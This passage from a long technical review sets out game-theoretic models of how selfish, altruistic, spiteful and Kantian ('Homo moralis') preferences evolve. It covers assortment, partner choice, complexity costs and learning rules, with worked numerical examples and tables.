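would choose. For twelve agents this weight is about −0.09, the stable effort is 6.47, and everyone earns 43.77 instead of 44.44. For a thousand agents the weight is about −0.001, which is hardly distinguishable from selfishness.

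This kind of spite gives the mutant an advantage because the mutant competes with the agents it harms. Unlike the spite in the fishing game, it doesn't depend on the partner's response or on whether efforts are complements or substitutes. It would bring no advantage if the mutant's partner belonged to one small group and the mutant competed for its place in the next generation with agents from many other groups.

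Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler used this effect in 1999 to explain why people might punish unfair offers even when nobody can tell that they are punishers. In their model, as Alger and Weibull describe it, pairs of people play a small ultimatum game twice, so that each is proposer once and responder once. The proposer can split 2 evenly or keep 2 − δ and offer δ, which is less than 1. Selfish responders accept any offer, while punishers find rejecting an unfair offer more satisfying than accepting δ.

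Suppose δ is 0.1 and one of twelve people is a punisher. Rejections are too rare to deter anyone, so everybody makes the unfair offer. The punisher always earns 1.9 as a proposer, because all the responders they can meet are selfish. As a responder, the punisher rejects 0.1 and earns nothing, for a total of 1.9. A selfish person earns 0.1 as a responder. As a proposer, they have a one in eleven chance of meeting the punisher and losing 1.9, so they average 1.73 in that role and 1.83 overall. The punisher earns more because everyone else can be matched with a punisher.

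In general, the punisher gives up δ, while each selfish person loses an average of (2 − δ)/(N − 1) because they sometimes meet the punisher. The punisher therefore earns more than the selfish people do on average if N is less than 2/δ, which is 20 in this example. In a population of 40, selfish people would average 1.95 and the punisher would still earn 1.9. If the unfair offer is less generous, the punisher loses less by rejecting it, so punishment can spread in larger populations.

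Punishers in the group of twelve continue to do better than non-punishers as they become more common, until there are seven of them. Proposers then expect so many rejections that everyone offers an even split. Punishers have nothing to reject, both types earn 2, and selection no longer favours either. Chance could later reduce the number of punishers until unfair offers return, and punishers would then do better again.

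Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo worked out in 2001 how far such effects limit the case for selfishness. According to Alger and Weibull, Ok and Vega-Redondo studied groups of any size drawn from a finite population, with private preferences and a continuous, strictly concave fitness function. Selfish preferences may be unstable when the population is small, but above some population size they are stable against every type that behaves differently. Small populations can be a problem partly because even a single mutant is a noticeable share of the population. Selfish residents who know it is there will adjust to it, as Alger notes, and may act in ways they never would among themselves.

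## Meeting one's own kind and choosing partners

In a large population with hidden motives and random meetings, selfish agents win because a rare mutant almost never meets another mutant, so how mutants treat each other has no effect on whether they spread. But people spend much of their time with relatives, neighbours and old schoolmates, who often got their preferences from the same source. A rare mutant may therefore meet its own kind quite often, even if neither party knows it.

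The economist Ted Bergstrom introduced the assortment index, σ, in 2003. It is the probability that a mutant's partner is also a mutant, minus the probability that a resident's partner is a mutant, as mutants become very rare. Residents then hardly ever meet mutants, so σ is the chance that a rare mutant meets its own kind. It is 0 if meetings are random and 1 if each type meets only itself.

### Where assortment comes from

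A child with a rare preference almost always has one parent with that preference and one without it. If each child is equally likely to take after either parent, the child's sibling shares the preference half the time, so σ is 1/2 for siblings. Bergstrom obtained this value in 1995 for strategies that depend on a dominant gene. σ is 1/4 for half-siblings and 1 for the cloned offspring of an asexual parent.

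Culture can have the same effect. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) considered children who each copy a parent's preferences with probability ρ and otherwise copy a random adult's. Two siblings are more likely than strangers to share a rare preference only if both copy a parent, so σ falls from 1/2 to ρ²/2, or 0.32 when ρ = 0.8. They also considered graduates who learn their business values at school and then form partnerships. If 30 per cent of graduates partner with a schoolmate and the rest with a random graduate, σ is 0.3.

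Staying close to home also produces assortment. If a new preference appears in one person whose descendants don't move far, its carriers may deal with each other as siblings in the next generation and as cousins in the one after that.

### What a rare mutant earns

With hidden motives, a rare mutant that does z among residents who do x has an average fitness of

(1 − σ)·w(z, x) + σ·w(z, z)

while residents average w(x, x). In the complements game (m = 10, k = 1/2), selfish residents choose an effort of 6.67 and earn 44.44. Suppose the players are siblings, so that σ is 1/2. A mutant that chooses 7.5 earns only 43.75 from residents, but it earns 46.88 from its own kind. Its average is 45.31, so it spreads.

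Residents can keep mutants out only if they already do what would be best for a rare mutant. In this example, they must choose an effort of 8, which earns them 48 each. A mutant that chooses any other effort averages 48 minus three quarters of the square of the difference between its effort and 8. A selfish mutant chooses 6.86. It takes advantage of the residents' effort and earns 48.98 when it meets them, more than they earn from each other. But half its meetings are with its own kind, where it earns 45.06, so it averages 47.02 and dies out.

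### *Homo moralis*

An agent would choose the effort that keeps mutants out if its utility had the same form as a rare mutant's average fitness:

(1 − κ)·w(x, y) + κ·w(x, x)

Alger and Weibull call an agent with this utility *Homo moralis*. The first term is the agent's fitness given what its partner does, and the second is what its fitness would be if its partner acted as it does. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, while one with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if everyone did it, a version of Kant's categorical imperative.

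Alger and Weibull published a theorem about these preferences in 2013 for interactions between pairs, and extended it to larger groups in 2016. They showed that if motives are hidden and the population is very large, *Homo moralis* with κ = σ is stable against every type that behaves differently, and all those types are unstable. The earlier result that selfishness wins under random meetings is the special case σ = 0.

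The proof follows from the two formulas. When κ = σ, residents choose x to maximize (1 − σ)·w(z, x) + σ·w(z, z) over all actions z, and this expression is what a rare mutant would earn by doing z. If the mutant also does x, it earns w(x, x), the same as the residents. If it takes an action that doesn't maximize the expression, it earns less. Conversely, if residents with some other preference take an action that doesn't maximize the expression, some other action would earn a rare mutant more than the residents earn, and a mutant committed to that action can invade. Because fitness and utility are continuous, these comparisons still hold when mutants are a small but positive share of the population.

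The theorem doesn't assume that anyone is moral. Alger and Weibull allowed every continuous utility function, and Alger says that they arrived at that of *Homo moralis* through the mathematics. Residents don't need to know that mutants exist or want to protect their group. They also don't believe that their partner will copy them, although *Homo moralis* behaves much as if it did. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024), which tries to separate moral from social motives in an experiment, notes that the moral term has an effect similar to that of falsely believing that one's own action influences the other person's.

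In larger groups, an agent has to consider how many of the others would do the same. The simplest version, which *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) applies to shoppers, assumes that each of the others would independently switch to the agent's action with probability κ. Suppose ten people can contribute to a public good, and each unit contributed costs the giver 1 and brings 0.4 to everyone, including the giver. A selfish person would lose 0.6 on each unit and so gives nothing. *Homo moralis* also counts 0.4κ for each of the nine others, so it contributes if κ is greater than 1/6.

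### A prisoner's dilemma between relatives

In the prisoner's dilemma that illustrated the secret handshake, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 4. Let x be an agent's probability of cooperating and y its partner's. The agent's expected fitness is

w(x, y) = 1 − x + 3y − xy

For *Homo moralis*, cooperating slightly more often has a cost of (1 − κ)(1 + y), because it lowers the agent's fitness given what its partner does. It also has a benefit of 2κ(1 − x), because the agent would be better off if both cooperated more often. In a population where everyone has the same κ and behaves alike, y equals x, and the cost and benefit balance at

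x = (3κ − 1)/(1 + κ)

When κ is below 1/3, this is negative, so the cost always exceeds the benefit and everyone defects. The table shows the result when κ has adjusted to the assortment index.

| Partners | σ and κ | Probability of cooperating | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half-siblings | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Siblings | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.56 |
| Clones | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Half-siblings in this game treat each other no better than strangers do, and full siblings cooperate only a third of the time. If siblings always cooperated, a mutant that always defected would earn 4 from residents and 1 from its own kind, and its average of 2.5 would beat the residents' 2. If siblings always defected, a mutant that cooperated half the time would earn 0.5 from residents and 1.75 from its own kind, and its average of 1.13 would beat the residents' 1. When residents cooperate a third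 of the time, a mutant that always defects averages 1.5 and one that always cooperates averages 1.33, both less than residents earn, so neither can invade.

Ordinary expected-utility maximizers who randomize are indifferent between the actions they randomize over. Siblings with κ = 1/2, however, strictly prefer to cooperate a third of the time when their partner does too. The utility of *Homo moralis* is quadratic in the probabilities it chooses, so it falls outside the class of preferences that Dekel and colleagues studied.

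### How moralists differ from altruists

An altruist cares about its partner's fitness. *Homo moralis* cares only about its own, but partly in an imagined situation where its partner does the same as it does. In the running example, the two motives lead to the same behaviour if the weights are equal. Alger shows that a population of altruists with α = σ and a population of moralists with κ = σ both choose

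x = m/[2 − (1 + σ)k]

When siblings play the complements game, a population of altruists with α = 1/2 and a population of moralists with κ = 1/2 both make an effort of 8, and selection favours neither type. But the two types would respond differently to an unusual partner. If an altruist expected its partner to make no effort, it would choose 5, as a selfish agent would, because its effort can't help a partner who does nothing. A moralist would choose 6.67.

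In the stag hunt, altruists can do worse. Suppose that two stag hunters earn 3 each, a lone stag hunter earns nothing, and a hare hunter earns 1. If a population of altruists all hunt hare, none wants to switch, because hunting stag alone would lower an altruist's own payoff without helping its partner. But if σ is 1/2, mutants that always hunt stag average 1.5 and spread. A moralist with κ = 1/2 would switch to stag, because it values hunting stag among hare hunters at 1.5, half of what it would earn if its partner did the same.

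Moralists are not always the best partners, though. Alger and Weibull credit the economist Ariel Rubinstein with an example of this. In one version, two people who both do A earn 0.5 each, and two who both do B earn nothing. If they do different things, the one who does A earns 2 and the one who does B earns 1. A visitor arrives in a country where everybody does A. A selfish visitor does B to earn 1 instead of 0.5. A perfect altruist also does B, and in both cases the local partner earns 2. A visitor with κ = 1 does A 60 per cent of the time, because that rate would be best if both people used it, and the local partner earns only 1.1 on average. The visitor does this whatever the local people do, and here it leaves both worse off than if the visitor were selfish.

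*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) also objects that if fitness is measured in money, *Homo moralis* cares only about monetary outcomes, actual or imagined, and so can't explain some regularities found in experiments.

### Where morality makes no difference

In some interactions, *Homo moralis* acts exactly as a selfish agent does. One example is a two-player constant-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, where the players' fitness always adds up to the same total c. If both players use the same strategy, each gets c/2 on average, whatever the strategy. The moral term in the utility function is therefore constant, so an agent with κ below 1 ranks its actions by its own fitness alone, and an agent with κ = 1 is indifferent among them. Assortment doesn't help mutants in these games, because when two mutants meet, one's gain is the other's loss.

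In the other case, a decision's outcome doesn't depend on what anyone else does. The two terms of the utility function are then identical, so *Homo moralis* makes the same choice whatever its κ.

Even where morality matters, its stable degree depends on whom people meet in that kind of interaction. People who deal with relatives at home and strangers in a market could evolve a κ of 1/2 at home and 0 in the market. Alger and Weibull suggest that people would then have a separate degree of morality for each kind of interaction.

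The exact form of the motive can also depend on how it is inherited. If siblings' strategies depend on a recessive gene instead of a dominant one, then according to Alger and Weibull, Bergstrom found that a stable strategy is an equilibrium for players with the utility

(3/5)·w(x, y) + (1/5)·w(x, x) + (1/5)·w(y, x)

which mixes selfish, moral and altruistic motives. In the prisoner's dilemma above, siblings with this utility would also cooperate a third of the time. At the margin, both utility functions count the effect of a partner's action at half the weight of the effect of one's own.

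### Assortment with visible motives

If partners can see each other's motives, an altruist benefits both from meeting other altruists and from any helpful response by its partner. In the running example, the stable altruism weight solves

α − σ = (1 − σα)(1 + α)k/2

With σ = 0, this gives the earlier result of k/(2 − k). When weights are between −1 and 1 and σ is below 1, the right-hand side has the same sign as k, so the stable weight is above σ for complements and below it for substitutes. Alger and Weibull prove this for a wider class of games, under the same restrictions as their result for random meetings. If neither party's action affects the other's incentives, the stable weight is exactly σ, in line with the biologist William Hamilton's rule that relatives should count in proportion to their relatedness.

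The table compares random meetings with meetings between siblings. For siblings with hidden motives, it gives the altruism weight that produces the same effort as κ = 1/2.

| Meetings | Motives | Complements: weight | Complements: fitness | Substitutes: weight | Substitutes: fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Hidden | 0 | 44.44 | 0 | 16.00 |
| Random | Visible | 0.33 | 46.88 | −0.20 | 15.63 |
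| Siblings | Hidden | 0.50 | 48.00 | 0.50 | 16.53 |
| Siblings | Visible | 0.77 | 49.48 | 0.23 | 16.30 |

Assortment raises fitness in both games, while visibility raises it only in the complements game. In the fishing game, siblings who can see each other's motives are less altruistic than siblings who can't, but they are no longer spiteful. The stable weight is zero when σ is 1/4, so half-siblings who fish the same lake would be selfish towards each other, and more distant relatives would be spiteful.

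Alger thinks the assumption that motives are visible may fit families well, since relatives can watch each other for years. She suggests that generosity within families may therefore vary with how people's ancestors lived, and be greater where they hunted whales together than where they farmed. This is as speculative as the similar conjecture about hunters and gatherers. As with random meetings, the result does not cover mutants with a secret handshake.

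### Choosing partners

In all these models, the degree of assortment, σ, is fixed in advance by things like family and schooling, and agents don't choose whom they meet. In a 2017 model, Jonathan Newton let σ evolve and found that Kantian preferences can prevail if their holders match only with each other. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2026), Wang and Wu let agents choose their partners according to their preferences.

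In their model, agents of two types in a very large population pair up to play a symmetric game with a finite number of actions. Each pair agrees on what to do, and the agreement may depend on a coin toss. The coin toss is useful when the best outcome requires partners to take different roles. In Rubinstein's game, for example, two agents with κ = 1 who randomize separately earn 0.9 each, but they would average 1.5 if a coin decided who did A and who did B.

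An outcome is stable if it meets two conditions. First, every agreement must be self-enforcing, meaning that each partner wants to do its part if the other does (a correlated equilibrium). Second, no two agents would both strictly prefer to leave their partners and make a self-enforcing agreement with each other. In both cases, agents judge by their subjective utility.

Wang and Wu call a type evolutionarily dominant if its average fitness is at least as high as any competitor's in every stable outcome, whatever the two types' shares of the population. A type is dominated if some competitor always does at least as well and sometimes does better.

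In one game, two partners earn the most in total when only one of them works. The worker then earns 2 and the idler earns 8. If neither works, each earns 3, and if both work, they earn less than 10 in total.

Selfish agents never work in this game, because idling gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Two selfish agents therefore get only 3 each, even if they can choose their partners freely. Agents who could trust each other to let a coin toss decide who works would average 5. In general, selfishness is dominant if selfish agents can sustain an efficient agreement (one that gives the pair the highest possible total payoff), and dominated otherwise.

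Agents who care only about the pair's total fitness are willing to work but don't mind who gets the 8. They will stay with a partner who always idles, so a type that insists on a better deal can earn more. Agents who care only about the total are dominant only in games where every efficient outcome gives both partners the same fitness. A fixed altruism weight between 0 and 1 also fails, because in some games the efficient outcome requires a larger sacrifice than that weight would justify.

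### Two preferences that win

Wang and Wu identify two types that are dominant in every game when motives are visible. The first, which they call morally constrained selfish, values an outcome at its own fitness if the pair's total is as high as possible, and at zero otherwise. An agent of this type who has the job in the example does it, because idling would make the outcome inefficient and so worth zero to it. But it won't accept always being the worker. Two such agents who average less than 5 can leave their partners and toss a coin with each other. Since no pair can earn more than 10, the competing type can't average more than 5.

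Agents of the second type, parochial efficient, value an outcome at the pair's total fitness if their partner is of the same type, and at zero otherwise. They therefore seek out their own kind and maximize the pair's total fitness. They don't care how the total is divided, but any fitness one of them gives up goes to another of the same type, so the type still averages 5.

*Homo moralis* judges what is moral by imagining both partners doing the same thing, but these two types can accept partners taking different roles. *Homo moralis* also trades its own fitness off against the moral goal, whereas morally constrained selfish agents consider their own fitness only when choosing among efficient outcomes.

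When agents can see each other's motives, any mixture of the two winning types can resist a small invasion. So can some populations of agents who prefer partners unlike themselves. In one example, two equally common types each care about a partner's fitness only if the partner is of the other type. Members of each type pair with the other and cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, though neither type would cooperate with its own kind. But a dominant type must be able to play efficiently with its own kind.

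### Choosing partners without seeing their motives

When motives are hidden, agents in Wang and Wu's model see only public labels. They know how common each type is among agents with a given label, but not which type a particular agent is. Two agents can leave their partners for each other only if both would gain no matter how agents of other types with the same label might respond to the offer.

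This requirement can keep morally constrained selfish agents in bad matches. In another of Wang and Wu's games, the best outcome for a pair gives one partner 4 and the other 2. Suppose that 20 per cent of the population are morally constrained selfish agents and the rest are of a competing type. The morally constrained agents all carry the same label, and 60 per cent of the agents with that label are of the competing type. Agents with this label make up half the population, and each is matched with a competing-type agent from the other half, who takes the role that earns 4. The morally constrained agents therefore earn 2, while the competing type, which has members in both roles, averages 3.25.

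Two morally constrained agents would average 3 if they could find each other and toss a coin for the better role. But an agent who proposes this to someone with its own label has a 60 per cent chance of getting a competitor, who takes the better role whatever the coin shows. The agent would get 2 from that match if it lost the toss and 0 if it won, because both would then take the same role. It therefore values the match at 1 and the proposal as a whole at 1.8, so it stays where it is. Wang and Wu prove that the morally constrained type is dominated whenever the efficient outcome requires one particular pair of unequal roles.

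Parochial efficient agents in the same position would leave. Their current partners are all of the other type, so they value their matches at zero. A 40 per cent chance of a partner of their own type, with whom they would earn 6 in total, is worth 2.4 to them, whatever the competitors do. Wang and Wu prove that this type remains dominant in every game when motives are hidden. In a stable outcome, partners always have the same label, and they play efficiently if any parochial efficient agents hold that label. Under random meetings, however, hidden motives allow inefficient behaviour to persist.

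This result depends on what the labels reveal. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff, parochial efficient agents and selfish agents can't share a label in a stable outcome, because the selfish agents won't keep an agreement to cooperate and the parochial agents won't settle for mutual defection. In a stable outcome, their labels therefore reveal their motives. Wang and Wu suggest that labels might become more informative as people watch who leaves whom and what they do next, but they don't model that process. They also assume that searching for a new partner doesn't reduce an agent's payoff and that everyone knows exactly how common each type is under each label. If selfish agents could keep copying the parochial agents' labels, the population might never reach a stable outcome, and the theorem can't be used to determine which type would do better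 in the meantime.

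## Fixed rules, the cost of complexity and learning

In most of the models with visible motives, including the one in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, unusual preferences succeed because partners respond to them. They can't succeed this way with a partner that always takes the same action.

In the fishing game (m = 10, k = −1/2), an agent with an altruism weight of −0.2 gains from its spite only because a selfish partner fishes less in response. If the partner's effort is instead fixed at 4, the spiteful agent chooses 4.2 and earns 15.96, while a selfish agent would earn 16.

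### Adding agents with fixed actions

In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022) let two kinds of agent compete. Some have an altruism weight and choose their best response to each partner, while others always take the same action. Every agent can see its partner's weight or fixed action before choosing.

When some players act on preferences and others follow fixed rules, no strategy is evolutionarily stable. In the complements game (k = 1/2), altruists with the stable weight of 1/3 choose an effort of 7.5 and earn 46.88 each. If a mutant always chooses 7.5, altruists and mutants still earn 46.88 whichever type they meet, so selection neither favours the mutant nor removes it.

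These altruists are only *neutrally stable*: no mutant earns more against residents than residents earn against each other, and any mutant that earns the same against residents earns no more against its own kind than residents earn against it. For an evolutionarily stable strategy, residents must earn strictly more than the mutant in the second comparison. The game's other neutrally stable strategy is to always choose the selfish equilibrium effort of 6.67. Selfish agents who respond to their partners can match this strategy but not beat it.

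Neutral stability gives the altruists little protection against chance. If agents with a fixed effort of 7.5 become more common by luck, being less altruistic becomes more profitable, because these agents don't reduce their effort in return. Their effect on selection is much like that of partners who can't see others' motives. Once fixed-effort agents make up about half the population, even a completely selfish mutant earns as much as the altruists.

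### The cost of choosing

Working out a best response is presumably harder than repeating one action, so DiGiovanni and colleagues subtract a small amount from the fitness of every agent that works one out. Any amount above zero breaks the tie between altruists and mutants that always choose 7.5. If it is 0.01, the altruists earn 0.01 less than the mutants, so the mutants spread. But a population with a fixed effort of 7.5 can't last either, since an agent that always chooses 6.88 earns 47.27 against it.

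The only strategy that survives this test is a fixed effort of 6.67, which is evolutionarily stable. Agents with other fixed efforts do worse against it, and an agent that calculates its response earns at most 44.43 instead of 44.44. Selfish agents who calculate also lose, so the result counts against calculation in general. The winners behave as selfish agents would, but don't need preferences to do so.

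### One motive for many games

An agent that plays one game needs only one fixed action, but an agent that plays many games may need a separate one for each. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore add a second cost, e, for each separate number that selection has to set. An agent with n different fixed actions has a cost of n × e. An agent that calculates has a cost of e for its altruism weight, which it uses in every game, plus c for calculating.

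Suppose agents divide their time equally between the complements game and the fishing game. Among agents that calculate, the gains and losses from a slight change in altruism cancel out at an altruism weight of about 0.15. Residents with this weight average 30.90 over the two games. Against them, an agent with one fixed action for both games can average at most 29.21. An agent with two fixed actions, 7.30 for the complements game and 4.38 for fishing, averages 31.04, which is 0.14 more than the residents. It also avoids the cost of calculating, c, but incurs the cost of one more rule, e. The residents can keep it out only if e is greater than 0.14 + c.

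DiGiovanni and colleagues explored this trade-off with simulations in which m was 1, so all payoffs were a hundredth of those above. Each simulation began with ten agents with random altruism weights or random fixed actions for two games. In each of 30 rounds, an agent usually switched to the best reply to a randomly chosen member of the population, allowing for complexity costs. (This procedure, called adaptive learning, suits agents that revise their behaviour during their lives better than it suits genetic inheritance.) Occasionally an agent switched to a random strategy instead, with a probability that began at 1 per cent and fell to zero, so most runs would have had no random switches. The simulations therefore test whether a better strategy can displace the residents, but reveal little about drift between equally good ones.

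The researchers set the cost of calculating at 0.00001, then set the cost per rule at roughly the lowest value that almost always led to a population of calculating agents. The simulations thus show how large the cost per rule has to be, and which motives evolve when it is large enough. With k = 1/2 in one game and −1/2 in the other, a cost per rule of 0.0015 was enough for every mix of the two games tested, close to the 0.0014 implied by the example above. A cost of 0.0015 is only about half a per cent of an agent's average payoff, but 150 times the cost of calculating.

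The motive that evolved depended on the mix of games. When the two games were equally common, agents were somewhat altruistic, even though the values of k were equal and opposite. The running example suggests that this happened because agents make more effort when their efforts reinforce each other, so the same change in altruism has a larger effect on fitness in the complements game.

When one game had a much stronger interaction than the other, it largely determined the motive even if agents seldom played it. With k = −0.75 in one game and 0.05 in the other, agents became spiteful once they spent about a tenth of their time in the first game, and spending more time in it made little difference. In the running example, a game's influence on the evolving motive is roughly proportional to k², so the first game would count about 225 times as much as the second for the same amount of time, before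 allowing for differences in effort. If k was between −0.1 and 0.1 in one game and almost zero in the other, the evolved weight was close to zero. When the games were nearly identical, a single fixed action was enough, and agents that calculated disappeared.

The return of other-regarding preferences did not always make the population better off. With k at 1/2 and −1/2 and no cost per rule, most populations ended up at the selfish equilibrium and had almost the lowest total payoff in the experiment. At a cost per rule of 0.0015, the total payoff was highest when fishing-type games made up 70 per cent of play or less, although at 70 per cent the evolved weight was only 0.0004, so the gain was negligible. The total payoff was nearly at its lowest when these games made up 90 per cent of play, and the motive that returned was spite. At intermediate costs, populations alternated between selfish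 agents that calculated and fixed-action agents that exploited them.

If the costs have the required ratio, altruism and spite can survive competition from fixed actions, but one weight now has to serve for every game, so it generally differs from the stable weight for any of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio may look unrealistic, but they argue that an agent has to develop the ability to calculate only once, whereas it has to learn a separate rule for each situation and recognize when to use it. This seems plausible for an animal that faces hundreds of situations. If an agent split its time among ten games and still gained an average of 0.14 by having a separate action for each, the cost per rule would have to exceed only about 0.016. Nobody in this literature has measured either cost, though, and the model still assumes that partners can see each other's motives.

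### Are handshakes too complicated?

Complexity costs also matter for the claim that mutants with a secret handshake can invade any inefficient population when motives are visible. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that these mutants need a more complex strategy than a fixed action or an altruism weight, because they must choose among several equilibria depending on whom they meet.

If the handshake lowers a player's payoff by 0.02 in the complements game and residents always choose 6.67, handshake mutants earn 44.42 against residents, who earn 44.44 against each other. Mutants earn 49.98 against each other, but when they are rare enough, they meet too seldom to offset the loss, so the inefficient population is evolutionarily stable. DiGiovanni and colleagues raise the same objection to Heller and Mohlin's efficiency result.

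But a cost just large enough to break ties can settle whether a population is formally stable without protecting it for long. The mutants in this example do better than residents once they make up about four in a thousand of the population. They could also spread from any smaller share if the assortment index were above 0.004, far below the 0.25 for half-siblings.

When residents calculate too, handshake mutants have to overcome only the difference between the two costs. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the handshake has the higher cost, and only conjecture that a large enough cost would stop handshake mutants from invading when agents play several games. Yet the altruists in their model already identify their partner's motive and work out an equilibrium for each pairing. A handshake adds only a rule for choosing between equilibria, which might increase the cost very little.

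### Preferences that have to work in random games

In *Smart Transformations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2015) also looked for preferences that do well across many games, but without complexity costs or visible motives. They generated thousands of symmetric two-player, two-action games, with each payoff a random whole number from 0 to 10. Agents could care about their own payoff, the sum of both payoffs, their own payoff minus their partner's, or regret, which is the difference between what an agent earned and the most it could have earned given what its partner did.

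Agents also differed in how they dealt with uncertainty. Some assumed their partner was equally likely to take either action. Others made no assumption about probabilities and chose the action whose worst possible outcome was best.

In one such game, action A might earn 2 if the partner does A and 10 if the partner does B, while action B earns 3 and 4 in the same cases. A cautious agent that cares about its own payoff chooses B, because the worst it can get is 3 instead of 2. A cautious agent that cares about regret chooses A, because it then misses out on at most 1, whereas with B it could miss out on 6.

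Agents who cared about their own payoff and assumed equal odds earned an average of 6.63 against partners of the same type. Cautious agents earned 6.46 against these partners if they cared about their own payoff and 6.64 if they cared about regret. Altruists and competitive agents who assumed equal odds earned about 6.3. Galeazzi and Franke prove that if everyone is cautious, regret is the only evolutionarily stable preference of the four.

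This is weaker evidence against selfishness than it may seem. When there are only two actions, an agent that minimizes its largest possible regret always makes the same choice as a selfish agent that assumes equal odds. Minimizing regret corrects for excessive caution and involves no concern for the partner. When all the types competed and occasionally mutated, about 66 per cent of the final population cared about regret and 28 per cent were selfish agents that assumed equal odds. But the two types behaved identically except in how they broke ties, so mutation probably determined their shares.

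The altruists did poorly, which fits the earlier finding that altruism fails when partners can't respond to it. Their results show little about visible altruism. They also show little about weak altruism, because these altruists cared as much about their partners as about themselves.

### Learning rules that evolve

In all these models, agents know what they want and either calculate the best way to get it or follow a fixed rule. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) studied agents that have to learn how to behave. In their model, selection acts on the rule an agent uses to decide which changes in its behaviour to keep.

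Two agents play a long repeated game. Each has a strategy that gives its probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. From time to time, an agent considers a small random change to its strategy. A selfish learner keeps the change if it raises its own payoff. A learner of the other type follows a rule called fairness-mediated team learning, which has two aims. Sometimes it keeps a change if it raises the pair's total payoff, and sometimes it keeps a change if it reduces the gap between the two payoffs. The probability that it considers the total is

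exp(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the current gap and σ is its tolerance for inequality (not the assortment index). With σ = 0.1, it considers the total 61 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.1, but only 1 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.3.

The researchers first tried a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and the partner gains 2. Two selfish learners ended up cooperating in only about 6 per cent of 100,000 runs, and both defected in most of the others. When one of the two was a team learner, they cooperated in more than 99 per cent of runs.

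A team learner can lead a selfish partner out of mutual defection. At first both earn nothing, so there is no gap between their payoffs, and the team learner tries to raise the total by cooperating occasionally. This benefits its partner and opens a gap. The team learner then changes its strategy to close the gap, for example by cooperating less after its partner defects. Eventually it cooperates often enough after its partner cooperates, and rarely enough otherwise, that the selfish learner earns more by cooperating.

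Both aims are necessary. Learners that cared only about the total payoff cooperated unconditionally, and their partners exploited them. Those that cared only about fairness ended up with equal but often low payoffs. Combining fairness with selfishness worked about as badly as selfishness alone.

The table shows how often pairs reached an approximately efficient outcome in other games. The snowdrift game has the structure of hawk-dove. In the hero game, both players do better by choosing different actions than by choosing the same one, but one of them gains more. "Taking turns" means that one player cooperates while the other defects, and the players alternate between these roles.

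| Game | Two selfish learners | One selfish and one team learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, cost 1 and benefit 2 | 6% | Over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is best | 5% | Over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is worst | 3% | 20% |
| Stag hunt, taking turns beats mutual defection | 63% | 90% |
| Stag hunt, taking turns is worst | 38% | 60% |
| Snowdrift, mutual cooperation is best | 25% | 98% |
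| Snowdrift, taking turns is best | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Hero game | Over 99% | Over 99% |

McAvoy and colleagues then let the two rules compete, with rules that earned more becoming more common. The result depended on how long agents had to learn before selection acted. In the first prisoner's dilemma, selfish learning took over if agents had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies. Between about 20 and 60 chances, the winner depended on how common each rule was at the start. With more than about 60, team learning took over even if it was very rare at first.

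The selfish learner in a mixed pair always earned at least as much as the team learner. But selfish learners did so badly with each other that they could still die out, as selfish agents do among visible altruists in the complements game. With enough time to learn, team learning also won in the other prisoner's dilemmas, both stag hunts and the first snowdrift game. It had no advantage in the last two games in the table, where selfish learners already reach efficient outcomes. But pairs of selfish learners ended up with similar payoffs in only 22 per cent of runs in the second snowdrift game and 32 per cent in the hero game. A team learner raised both figures above 99 per cent, but selection on average payoffs doesn't favour an equal division.

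For each game, team learning's designers chose the σ that gave a team learner the highest payoff against a selfish one. This gave team learning some advantage, although they report similar results with a single value of 0.25. They also tested only a few of the vast number of possible rules. Another simulation suggests that team learners can at least resist a bully, a fixed strategy that kept its partner's gain over mutual defection at a third of its own. A selfish learner learned to cooperate fully with the bully, because that was the only way to raise its own payoff, but a team learner did not.

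This work weakens the case for selfishness without relying on visible motives. The selfish learner needs to know only which changes to its own strategy would raise its own payoff, though the team learner must also be able to compare both players' payoffs. The motive also plays a different role than in the earlier models, where an altruist with a visible weight of 1/3 sustains an effort that selfish agents would abandon. Two selfish agents could also sustain the payoffs that team learners reach, but team learning makes a pair much more likely to find them.

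### Selfish learners that cooperate

Selfish learners may not always need this help. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026), 2,500 selfish agents all play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with each other, in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 1. Each agent has one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates and another after its partner defects. At every step, all the agents adjust both probabilities in the direction that most increases their own payoff.

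When all the agents learned at the same rate, they ended up defecting. When their rates varied widely, from 0.01 to 0.39 around the same average, they eventually returned cooperation almost always and forgave about half of defections. Their payoffs were nearly as high as under full cooperation.

In this game, a selfish agent gains from cooperating only if its partner is at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Few agents start out this responsive, so everyone learns to stop forgiving defection. Fast learners also stop returning cooperation, but some slow learners are still returning it when forgiveness has disappeared. These slow learners make cooperation worthwhile for others, and the population gradually recovers. In 500 simulations of each kind, populations with varied learning rates always recovered from random disturbances, while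 those with a uniform rate never did.

The 6 per cent success rate of selfish learners in pairs may therefore be due as much to learning in pairs as to selfishness. Wolfe and Plotkin found that small random errors in learning could also lead a large population with a uniform learning rate to cooperate, but could not do so in an isolated pair. In populations of ten, outcomes were mixed even when learning rates varied. The learning rates did not evolve, so it is unclear whether selection would preserve the variation that cooperation depends on.

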